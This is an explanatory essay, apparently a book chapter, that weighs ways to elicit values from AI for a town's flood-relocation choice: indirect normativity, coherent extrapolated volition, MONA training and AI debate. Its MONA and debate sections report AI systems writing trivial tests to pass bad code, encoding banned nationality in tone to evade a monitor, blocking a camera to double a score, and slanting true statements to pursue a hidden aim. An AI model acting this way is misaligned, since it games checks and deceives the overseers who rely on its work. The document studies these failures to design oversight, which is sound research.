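An AI that can't forecast what a town will look like in 2046 may still know quite well what will happen there tomorrow. Christiano and colleagues use this difference in an appendix to their 2021 report. They can't use their method to ask the AI how good an action's consequences are, so they propose asking only factual questions about the near future. People use the answers to decide whom to trust, and the people they trust make the harder judgments later.

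This is a form of *indirect normativity*, which means defining what is good by a procedure instead of stating it. One such procedure, according to the reference entry *Indirect normativity*, is to work out what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. A short essay, *Indirect decision theory*, explains the motive. A utility function, which gives every possible world a score, can probably describe a person's preferences. But the function is unlikely to be simple, and the person doesn't know it. The essay therefore defines the score of a world *w* indirectly:

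*U*(*w*) = how good I would judge *w* to be after an idealized process of reflection

Nobody can carry out that reflection today. Christiano and colleagues divide it into steps small enough for a person to judge.

### A chain of trusted people

Their example concerns one person whose AI is deciding whether to lock the door. In the river town, that person could be the schoolteacher.

1. The AI considers both actions. Each leads to a possible tomorrow, with a possible version of the schoolteacher in it.
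2. The schoolteacher asks factual questions about the two versions, such as whether each has eaten and whether the camera shows what really happened. With the door locked, tomorrow's schoolteacher has had dinner. With the door unlocked, tomorrow's schoolteacher has missed a meal.
3. The schoolteacher chooses to trust the fed version. This choice doesn't require knowing why an unlocked door would cost anyone a meal, or what either version will go on to do in life.
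4. The fed schoolteacher then chooses a version from the day after. Since tomorrow's schoolteacher doesn't exist yet, the AI has to predict the choice. Suppose one candidate will spend the day with a hydrologist and the other with a salesman for the ridge development. The fed schoolteacher would probably prefer the first.
5. The process repeats many times. The AI then takes whichever action tonight it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

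At one link a day, the chain would reach the relocation's twentieth year after about 7,300 links. By then the schoolteacher may have learned enough to judge things that nobody in the town understands now. Today's schoolteacher only has to decide who is in a better position to judge them.

The chain can include people other than one person's future selves. Christiano and colleagues make future selves the default because people tend to trust versions of themselves that are similar to them, but someone who is close to death or knows a wiser person could choose someone else. They think the same reasoning applies almost unchanged to a group, a firm or a neighbourhood, so a council could start a chain too. People could also have help with each choice. For example, two AI systems might debate which candidate deserves more trust and settle their disagreements by asking the predictor factual questions.

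The actual version is more complicated because the future is uncertain. The schoolteacher would choose between probability distributions over possible successors, and each later choice would have to combine the preferences of everyone who might be making it. Christiano and colleagues say that combining these preferences raises questions that are not straightforward, though they expect to resolve them. They also expect every person in the chain, not just the last, to judge the state of the world as well as the next successor.

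### What the chain takes for granted

Like the case for narrow elicitation, the chain relies on the assumptions that people are fairly easy to keep safe, even while the AI gathers influence on their behalf, and that hard choices can wait. Christiano and colleagues also assume that the AI can do basic reasoning about what people want and what they will say later, and that the people in the chain are reasonable and can do basic reasoning about their situation.

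Patience, together with the assumption that keeping people safe takes few resources, amounts to what Christiano calls "strategy stealing", the idea that an AI working for people can copy whatever strategy a rival AI would use to gain influence for itself. The town is a hard case for that assumption, because keeping its people safe is the part that takes a lot of resources.

The assumption about the AI's reasoning is weaker than it seems. The AI has to keep the residents safe, gain resources useful for many purposes, and use them once the residents know what they want. It does not have to know what the schoolteacher will think in 2046 about the river, the churchyard or the new high street. It needs to recognise little more than that the residents, whatever they come to think of the river, will almost certainly be unhappy if they have no money left and no land to move to.

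Christiano and colleagues expect an AI to have this much foresight because it would need the same foresight to seek power for itself. It would have to reason about resources that its future copies would use to gain more resources for still later copies. Reasoning about a long chain of human successors is similar, so the AI would only need to understand, in addition, what people want from one day to the next. If no AI can plan that far ahead, they are content for theirs to focus on the near term, because no rival would be gaining an advantage.

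This is a reasonable answer to the poor record of long-range forecasts, since predicting that people will want options is much safer than predicting the size of a treasury 210 turns into a strategy game. But the argument is comparative. It shows that an AI working for people need not fall behind its rivals, and it gives little help in choosing between good uses of the same money. Every pound the council saves for the residents of 2046 is a pound it does not spend on dry cellars now, and keeping options open doesn't settle how much to save.

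The chain also requires honest answers at every link, so the original elicitation problem remains. Friedl and colleagues show that correct feedback cannot rule out a human simulator, which would report that tomorrow's schoolteacher had eaten whenever the footage gave that impression. If the AI misleads the schoolteacher at the first link, the wrong person chooses every later successor.

### Fred's diamond

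The idea is older than ARC. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) introduces it with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Somebody who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses *volition* to mean what Fred would choose if he knew better, and proposes that a powerful AI should act on the volition of humanity as a whole. This is what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, to the extent that their wishes would agree.

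Three quantities describe how this extrapolation could go wrong. *Spread* is high when nobody can predict what a person would come to want. *Muddle* is high when the wants contradict each other, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. When spread is high, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide.

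In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to define such a goal precisely. He defined a person's values as whatever a simulated copy of that person would eventually decide on, given a hypothetical environment and powerful resources to think with. Christiano did not consider this an adequate way to control AI, but thought it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results. The term "indirect normativity" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who discusses the approach in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Positive Alignment* (2026) counts coherent extrapolated volition as an early version of the approach.

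The 2012 definition relies on what a person would decide in circumstances nobody has ever lived in. Such a person might think quite differently from anyone real, and an AI might struggle to predict their decisions. The 2021 chain instead uses people who could exist in futures the AI is already considering. Each person differs only a little from the last, but the differences can add up to a large change over the whole chain.

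Yudkowsky thought that a person helping a friend should not extrapolate beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. Each link of the chain roughly follows this rule, but the whole chain may not. Today's schoolteacher might find the views of the 7,300th incomprehensible, and the AI would still act on them tonight. Yudkowsky's essay suggests a possible safeguard, which is to make it much easier for distant future selves to veto actions than to demand them. If a distant successor warned against building on the ridge, the AI would hold off, but it would need much stronger grounds to demolish the old town at a successor's request. Within days of drafting this safeguard, Yudkowsky decided that it probably did not belong in the AI's starting procedure, because it could make a bad starting point too hard to change. The ARC outline has no such safeguard.

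### Averaging out the advertisement

Tomorrow's schoolteacher may have eaten but also seen the paperclip advertisement, and narrow elicitation would not flag this. The last person in the chain would then approve of a world full of paperclips, and the AI would help create it.

To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues would compare the many futures that look equally good today. Suppose the schoolteacher could have seen any of 1,000 advertisements tonight and has no strong preference among them. The AI predicts how each of the 1,000 later schoolteachers would rate the paperclip world. If 999 give it −10 and the one who saw the marketer's advertisement gives it +100, the average rating is

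(999 × (−10) + 100) / 1,000 = −9.89

The AI therefore treats the paperclip world as a bad outcome, although neither it nor the schoolteacher has identified the manipulation. But if the converted schoolteacher rated the paperclip world +10,000, the average would be slightly above zero, because that one rating would outweigh the other 999. Limiting the range of ratings, or counting votes instead, would prevent this. Christiano and colleagues say that formalizing the idea would involve many complications, and they call it only their best current guess.

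If the AI compares only its own possible actions, such as locking or unlocking the door, the marketer's advertisement appears in every future and the average reflects the advertisement's influence. The AI therefore also has to consider what the marketer might have done instead, which requires it to be about as capable as the marketer. A less capable AI might know that somebody is trying to sell paperclips without being able to work out how. Christiano and colleagues hope that general reasoning of this kind could still produce rough estimates of the alternatives, which they describe as plausible but far from certain.

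The comparison may also require answers that the AI doesn't have. For example, "What would the schoolteacher think in five years if the marketer had chosen a different advertisement?" is about a choice that another agent never made. An AI that selects its actions by comparing their consequences has probably considered similar questions about its own choices, but it may never have worked out the answers for a rival or for future copies of itself. Christiano and colleagues think this could remain an open problem even after somebody solves narrow elicitation.

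The AI may also be the manipulator, since it could be easier to make the residents of 2046 delighted with whatever they have than to give them anything worth having. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a future should be evaluated by someone who doesn't live in it. For example, residents from a future with a levee could judge the relocation by questioning today's AI about it. A planner would then gain nothing by making the ridge's residents easy to please. But the evaluators may want different things from anyone who would live there. After twenty more years beside the river, they may think poorly of a town whose residents no longer miss the river, though the residents may be right not to miss it.

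Averaging also goes wrong if most of the possible futures would derange people, which is why Christiano and colleagues favour conditions close to those people are adapted to. They don't similarly favour whatever would happen if nobody intervened, because somebody else may already be manipulating that default. Where the AI is unsure, it could shield people from some changes or agree with other AIs to make changes slowly. They consider this a general difficulty of rapid technological change, not an alignment problem as such. For the town, a preference for familiar conditions would favour staying by the river. That may be wise, but it is a judgment about how to live, introduced through a rule meant to protect people's reasoning.

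Selecting a favourite successor from a very large number of candidates is also risky. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes "marketing worlds", which rank highly because everything in them appeals to the inspector, but which may be terrible in other respects. Choosing at random among the top candidates may help if only a few of them contain a hidden evil, but not if marketing worlds fill the top of the list. Christiano and colleagues similarly let people spread their trust over many successors when the highest-ranked one is unusually likely to choose badly, which works only if most of the candidates are sound.

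### Drift, starting points and choices that cannot wait

Small risks of error could add up over a long chain. If each daily link had a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing trust to somebody seriously misguided, and nobody corrected the mistake, the chance of at least one such error in 7,300 links would be about 52%.

Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary life carries the same risk. People's daily choices affect who they become, and their hope of reaching good conclusions already depends on each day's self safely handing over to the next. People can also be as cautious in choosing successors as they are in the rest of life. The comparison is fair for a person who changes slowly among friends who notice, but weaker when an AI searches through thousands of possible selves. The search may mistakenly favor selves that only seem good, through errors that ordinary life would rarely produce.

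Caution also requires a standard for which changes are improvements. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that guarding against harmful changes in values requires taking a position on which values are better. It suggests a modest test, under which a new value is an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one. The schoolteacher could apply this test to each successor. A successor would pass if they started to care about the seasonal workers after learning that the plan leaves the workers' camp on the flood plain. A successor would fail if they started to love paperclips after seeing an advertisement, unless they could name what their earlier values had overlooked. The test would slow drift in clear cases, but people would still have to agree on what counts as an error.

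The end of the chain may depend on its starting point. Two copies of the schoolteacher might come to trust different arguments if they heard the same ones in a different order or in a different mood. Yudkowsky allowed that different reasonable starting definitions of volition might lead to different stable results, or might all converge. *On the limits of idealized values* identifies three problems with the view that people should value whatever an idealized version of themselves would value. Choosing the right idealization seems to require values (circularity), different idealizations may give different answers (indeterminacy), and a person who waits to learn what their idealized self would value is avoiding a choice they have to make (passivity).

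Other critics doubt that humanity has a shared destination. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea of a hidden goal that AI must help humanity discover, and *Positive Alignment* does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) objects that coherent extrapolated volition would let an AI deceive people if their idealized selves approved of a well-meant deception. It proposes minimum standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no extrapolated wish could override, arguing that almost any goal depends on them.

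The chain doesn't need to lead to a single destination. If reasonable people could end up in many different places, most of them may still be far better than a paperclip world or a town on poisoned soil, and the AI can keep several of them within reach. The floor would fit the chain well, since the chain already depends on honest answers. This defence works better for the schoolteacher than for the town. A chain that starts with the landowners may end somewhere the tenants would never have chosen, and both outcomes may be reasonable. Yudkowsky's rule for combining wishes considers how strong and consistent preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, settled preference of 10% of people might counter a slight, muddled preference of 60%. Adopting that rule is itself a decision about fairness, and it has to come before the chain can advise anyone.

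Some choices also cannot wait for wiser successors. If the council buys out and demolishes a street, no later resident can restore it, and if the council does nothing, the next flood may kill people. Christiano and colleagues consider a milder case, in which a later person in the chain finds that the AI has no way to get them food for the night and wishes it had acted differently earlier. They want the AI to use such predicted regrets when it acts now, but say that this adds significant complications. One is that the regretful person must be willing to condemn their own past, and a resident who met their spouse on the ridge may not call the move a mistake, even if it was.

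Christiano and colleagues also answer the worry that later people might never work out what is good. They argue that those people will have generations to think and can build any tools they like, including other kinds of AI, so if they can't solve the problem, there is not much hope of a solution. This is a good reason not to settle everything now, but it does not help with decisions that have to be made soon.

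### Does this elicit values?

With the chain, the AI doesn't need to answer "is this plan good?" People make the value judgments by choosing successors. The AI supplies facts about possible futures and predictions of what informed people would choose, which are the same two things a reporter for the considered verdict needs.

Indirect normativity therefore removes the need to elicit values, rather than extending elicitation to cover them. It may require elicitation to answer more questions, but these are factual questions about choices that nobody made. Designers must still make some value judgments that no successor can make for them, including who starts the chain, how to combine the views of a divided group, and which conditions count as normal.

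The council could still use the idea without building a chain of 7,300 links. If temporary flood barriers and an option to buy the ridge would keep the residents safe for five years, the idea favours that plan over an immediate buyout, because it leaves more decisions to better-informed people. If the barriers would not hold, the council has to choose now between relocation and the permanent levee, and the chain does not settle which is better.

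## Can a verdict be assembled when none is stored?

If temporary barriers would not hold, the council has to judge the plans now, and the system may have no judgment to report. The council could still assemble one by getting forecasts from the system and supplying the values itself, by approving the plan one step at a time, or by having AI systems argue for rival plans before a judge. A question about the diamond has a correct answer to aim at, but these procedures need some other target.

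### Forecasts from the system, values from the town

Suppose relocation has a 70% chance of keeping the residents safe from floods but means losing the old quarter by the river. The levee has only a 50% chance but keeps the old quarter. The council values safety at 100 points and the old quarter at *w* points. The expected values are

relocation: 0.7 × 100 = 70

levee: 0.5 × 100 + *w* = 50 + *w*

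Relocation is better if *w* is below 20, and the levee is better if it is above 20. A better forecast can change this threshold, which is 100 times the difference between the two chances of safety, but it can't determine *w*. If relocation's chance fell to 60%, the threshold would drop to 10. A resident who values the old quarter at 15 would then switch to the levee, while one who values it at 50 would prefer the levee either way. The council could therefore first ask residents how much they value the old quarter, and pay for more forecasting only if many of their answers are near the threshold.

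The sum also includes a less obvious value judgment, since it counts the old quarter's full value in the levee's favor even if the levee fails and the river ruins the houses. If the quarter matters only while it stays dry, the levee is worth 50 + 0.5*w* and the threshold doubles to 40. Residents whose families have lived with floods for generations might prefer the original sum.

In this procedure, the forecasts are right or wrong depending on what happens, and the residents' own weights stand in for a correct answer about values. A mistaken weight can show up as an inconsistency. Someone who values the old quarter at 10 should give it up for any gain in safety of more than ten percentage points. If they would refuse a gain of 40 points, they have misjudged the weight or care about something the sum leaves out. A mistaken forecast may not show up until the town has moved. Honest elicitation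 helps a great deal with forecasts, because the system may know about poisoned soil that makes the 70% too high. But it can't supply a long-range forecast that the system never made.

Small errors in a forecast also grow with the length of the plan. Suppose relocation takes ten steps, all of which must succeed, and that failures are independent. To reach the 70% in the example, each step needs about a 96.5% chance of success. If the true chance is 95%, only a point and a half lower, the whole plan's chance falls to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and the threshold halves from 20 to 10. At 90% per step, the plan's chance is only about 35%. Relocation would then be less safe than the levee, and even a resident with no attachment to the old quarter should reject it.

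The steps of a real plan are seldom independent. If the only danger were that a future council might stop funding the whole plan, ten steps with a 95% chance each could all succeed 95% of the time. The council can also stop after a failed step and change the plan, which multiplying the probabilities leaves out. So the system has to forecast how the steps depend on each other as well as how likely each one is to succeed.

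### Choosing the facts

Somebody had to decide that safety and the old quarter belonged in the sum. The sum leaves out the rents tenants would pay on the ridge and what happens to the seasonal workers' camp, which in effect gives them a weight of zero. The council can't avoid the choice by asking about everything, because a twenty-year plan affects more things than anybody could read about. It could let each group in the town name the facts it wants before anyone sees a forecast, but it would still have to decide which groups to ask.

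A system that chooses which facts to present can tilt the verdict without saying anything false. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) model this mathematically, with an AI that tries to win a debate but also has a hidden second aim, such as revealing information about a matter the judge was not asked to assess. Many sets of accurate statements would win, so the AI can pick one that also serves the second aim. A small slant in each round hardly affects its chance of winning, but the information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland, Zhu and Xue suggest checking for a slant that persists over several rounds, which makes more work for the judge.

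The model measures how much information the debate conveys, so it doesn't show how far the debate would sway a human judge. But a relocation planner could do something similar by giving flood depths house by house and mentioning the churchyard once. A direct translator would not solve this, because every answer would be true. The council could ask for the facts most likely to change the residents' verdicts, but to choose them, the system has to predict how the residents would respond.

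### Approving steps by foresight

The council could also judge the plan in smaller pieces. This matters most when training shapes the planner, because ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a system for outcomes. A planner trained on simulated towns and rewarded according to the final survey might learn a sequence of steps that drives away everyone who would complain, and training could strengthen that sequence even if nobody understood it.

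Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this kind of strategy multi-step reward hacking. It needs at least two steps, neither of which would earn the reward alone. Their remedy, whose full name is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, changes what the system learns to maximise at each step:

ordinary training: reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval now

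The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its results. A relocation planner could still learn to open the school early, because the council's officers can see why families would follow it. But it would gain nothing by preparing a later trick that the officers do not foresee. This removes the incentive to control later events, as Farquhar and colleagues prove, but the incentive to influence the approval itself remains.

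The researchers tested the method on three tasks. In one, a language model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. The overseer rewarded correct tests but did not check whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then passed them with bad code. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on separate tests the researchers had kept back.

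In another task, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in its tone, describing identical finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and its decisions were about as good as possible without knowing the nationality.

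The last task is a small version of the vault. A system has to push a box into a hole on a grid in view of a camera. The game ends when the camera detects a box going in, so a system that blocks the view can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed from the released results that ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time, while training with MONA never did and produced the intended behavior 99.9% of the time.

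That result relied on ideal approval, calculated from a policy that already behaved properly. Heath replaced it with classifiers trained on examples to judge which actions to approve. With the best classifier, the system still didn't cheat, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training runs were very short, so the system may not have learned the task yet. The council's officers would be imperfect judges too. Farquhar and colleagues found that noisy approval could still work on the grid, but noisier approval required the system to plan further ahead for itself, which makes cheating more likely.

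MONA relies on the overseer's foresight instead of a correct answer. This protects against multi-step tricks only while the overseer's approval stays independent of results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the later decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the hidden encoding of nationality returned. Even a prediction market is a risky source of approval, because traders might see that a trick will earn a high reward and raise the price of success. The overseer would then unknowingly approve the trick.

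This makes it harder to correct a wrong verdict. If opening the school early goes badly, the officers can learn from it and judge the next plan differently. But the more directly results feed into the system's reward, the more the old incentive returns.

A system trained with MONA will also generally earn less measured reward than one trained on results, and may miss strategies that are good for reasons its overseers can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to top Go players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably never have taught it. The trained system can still outperform its overseer, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the system does at least as well as the expert. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time,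 because the possible harm was still limited. For the town, MONA would rule out buyout schedules that no officer understands, whether disastrous or brilliant.

MONA still requires value judgments. The officers make a series of small ones, and mistakes in them add up as forecasting mistakes do. Ten acceptable steps could also happen to form an unacceptable plan, although training would not push the system toward one.

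Honest elicitation helps the overseer with each approval. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the system could explain why an action is a good idea before the overseer decides, but they warn that this makes it easier for the system to win approval with a single misleading step. A reporter that stated only what the system knew about the soil would be safer than a system that argued for the plan.

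### Arguing before a judge

Another way to get information out of a persuasive system is to give it an opponent. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to argue with each other. Both answer a question, then take turns making short statements to win over a human judge. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. They continue until neither can say anything that would change the judge's mind.

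The hope behind debate is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a judge can follow one line of argument and learn something about all the arguments the debaters could have made. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur learning which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching them play.

The holiday example combines a question of fact, whether the passport will arrive, with one for the judge to decide, whether beaches are better than mountains. A debate about the relocation would work much like forecasts to which the town adds its own values, except that an opponent would have a reason to mention the rents or the workers' camp if the planner left them out.

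Debate could also allow for plans that are on a par. Under the original rules, Alice may argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To win, Bob has to name an advantage of one place that the judge thinks no advantage of the other offsets. Recent trials with people made the judge choose between two sides, so they don't show how well this would work. Irving and colleagues also thought it was easy to doubt that debate would work for complex moral questions, where people might not give up mistaken moral sentiments.

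### Trials on contested claims

The best evidence about debate with human judges concerns disputed facts. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims that experts had already checked against scientific papers. In some sessions, two AI systems argued opposite sides. In the others, called consultancy, a single AI adviser argued for one side, which was as likely to be wrong as right.

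*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The experiments used ten unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, such as supersonic aircraft, and were designed so that about half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the judges heard the AI systems.

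| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All judges in Rahman and colleagues | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| Individual judges in Carro and colleagues | 41.3 → 57.6 | 51.3 → 48.8 |

Debate improved accuracy in both trials. The single adviser did not reliably improve it, so a council that consults only the system that wrote the plan may judge no more accurately than it would alone. When Rahman and colleagues' adviser argued against a judge who was right, the judge kept the right answer only about half the time.

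After debate, the judges were still wrong on about 30% of the COVID-19 claims and 42% of the scientific ones. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. They also report that the benefit carried over to related claims that the judges had not heard debated, but that improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

Debate did not reliably make AI judges more accurate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The council should therefore be cautious about replacing its own judges with a model to save time.

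The way debaters present an argument also affects people's verdicts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. They rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, include fallacies, or exploit first impressions. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The estimate may be too high, because they kept only debates in which the rewriting had swayed at least one AI judge. The sample was too small to show an effect for any one technique.

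Training on debates can make these problems better or worse. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without an opponent, the solver learned to give wrong answers that the judge rated highly. Adding a critic that argued against each solution prevented much of this. It also raised peak accuracy by about two percentage points, closing 45% of the gap between training with the weak judge alone and training with correct answers. But in early trials the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing at length, so the experimenters limited it to 150 words.

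They hope to use debate on tasks without an answer key, including trade-offs between values. Nobody would know when to stop training on such tasks, so it is encouraging that accuracy with a critic stayed near its peak. But they could measure this only because mathematics has correct answers.

### Debates with no right answer

Experimenters have also tried debate on moral questions, where the judge's accuracy is undefined. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) began with 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, and kept the 145 on which four models gave stable answers. They told each model that the judge held views opposed to its own, then let it choose a side. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour.

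The models won more often when they argued for what they had said they believed, which is mildly encouraging. But another model, comparing single arguments, rated the insincere ones clearer and more relevant, and a sincere debater may still be wrong.

The judge, an AI model, seems to have relied heavily on its own opinions. When the same question came up in different debates, it chose the same side about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing. If the questions had been factual, an answer key would have shown whether this was good judgment or stubbornness. When debaters spoke in turn, the judge also tended to favour the second speaker.

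The format of a discussion also affects the verdict that models reach together. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had three models discuss, in pairs and for up to four rounds, who was at fault in 1,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit, chosen because they had divided users most. When both models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3.1% of the dilemmas, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs in 28 to 41%. Models that settled a disagreement therefore usually settled on the verdict of GPT-4.1, which was also the most likely to say that the storyteller was not at fault. When the models spoke in turn, GPT-4.1 was much more likely to follow whoever had spoken before it. A council that used such a panel could get a different verdict on the ridge by changing the order of speakers.

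Debate may still help bring out the values at stake. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026) describes a test in which 120 judges from university debate teams rated debates without knowing who had written them. The judges gave GPT-5.4's debates 6.01 out of 7 for making values clear, slightly above the 5.77 for human debates. But human debates scored highest for keeping to a central set of values, and on that point they won 74% of direct comparisons between debates on the same topic. An AI debate about the relocation might therefore set out every value the plan affects but give the council little sense of which ones should decide it.

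In all of these debates, the judge's opinion takes the place of a correct answer. Honest elicitation could help by settling factual disputes. If a reporter could reveal whether the soil on the ridge was poisoned, the debaters could no longer win by confusing the judge about it, and would have to argue about what the town should value.

### Checking a verdict without an answer key

The council can test these verdicts as it would test a label-free method, by changing something that should not affect them. The easiest change is to reverse the order of the plans. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) shows that passing such a test proves little.

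Researchers took 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that nobody could fulfil both duties in any of them. Gemma-4, a small language model, wrote competing arguments about each dilemma, judged which were better and was trained on its own judgments. After training, the share of its verdicts that changed when the options swapped places fell from 14.3% to 6.6% on a separate set of ambiguous dilemmas. Its judgment didn't otherwise improve. When the same dispute was told from each side, the model agreed with both storytellers about as often as before (45.3% before training and 44.0% after). It accepted users' framing of a problem more often, and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

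Improving a model's results on one check can also worsen its results on another. With four well-chosen examples in its prompt, the untrained model changed its answer less often when the options were swapped (2.1% of the time) and was less likely to side with the storyteller. But it accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts, up from 5.2%.

The council should therefore run several checks and count a failure as stronger evidence than a pass:

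- **Change the storyteller.** A landowner and a tenant could each describe the same plan. If the verdict favours whoever wrote the description, it reflects the description more than the plan.
- **Change the style but not the evidence.** The verdict should survive a shorter summary with less jargon.
- **Change the procedure.** The council could use different judges and speaking orders. If the verdict varies, it should report the split instead of hiding it in a majority vote.
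- **Change a fact that matters.** If poisoned soil under the new school makes no difference to the verdict, the procedure is consistent only because it ignores the plan.
- **Include a plan with a known flaw.** This measures how often the procedure finds serious defects, though not how well it decides close cases such as the ridge and the levee.

The council can also test parts of the verdict against events while there is still time to act. Before the move begins, it could write down that it will stop the buyouts if fewer than 300 households have moved by 2031, or if rents on the ridge rise by more than a fifth. Choosing those limits is a value judgment, but if the residents agree on them in advance, neither side can pick limits that suit it after seeing the results.
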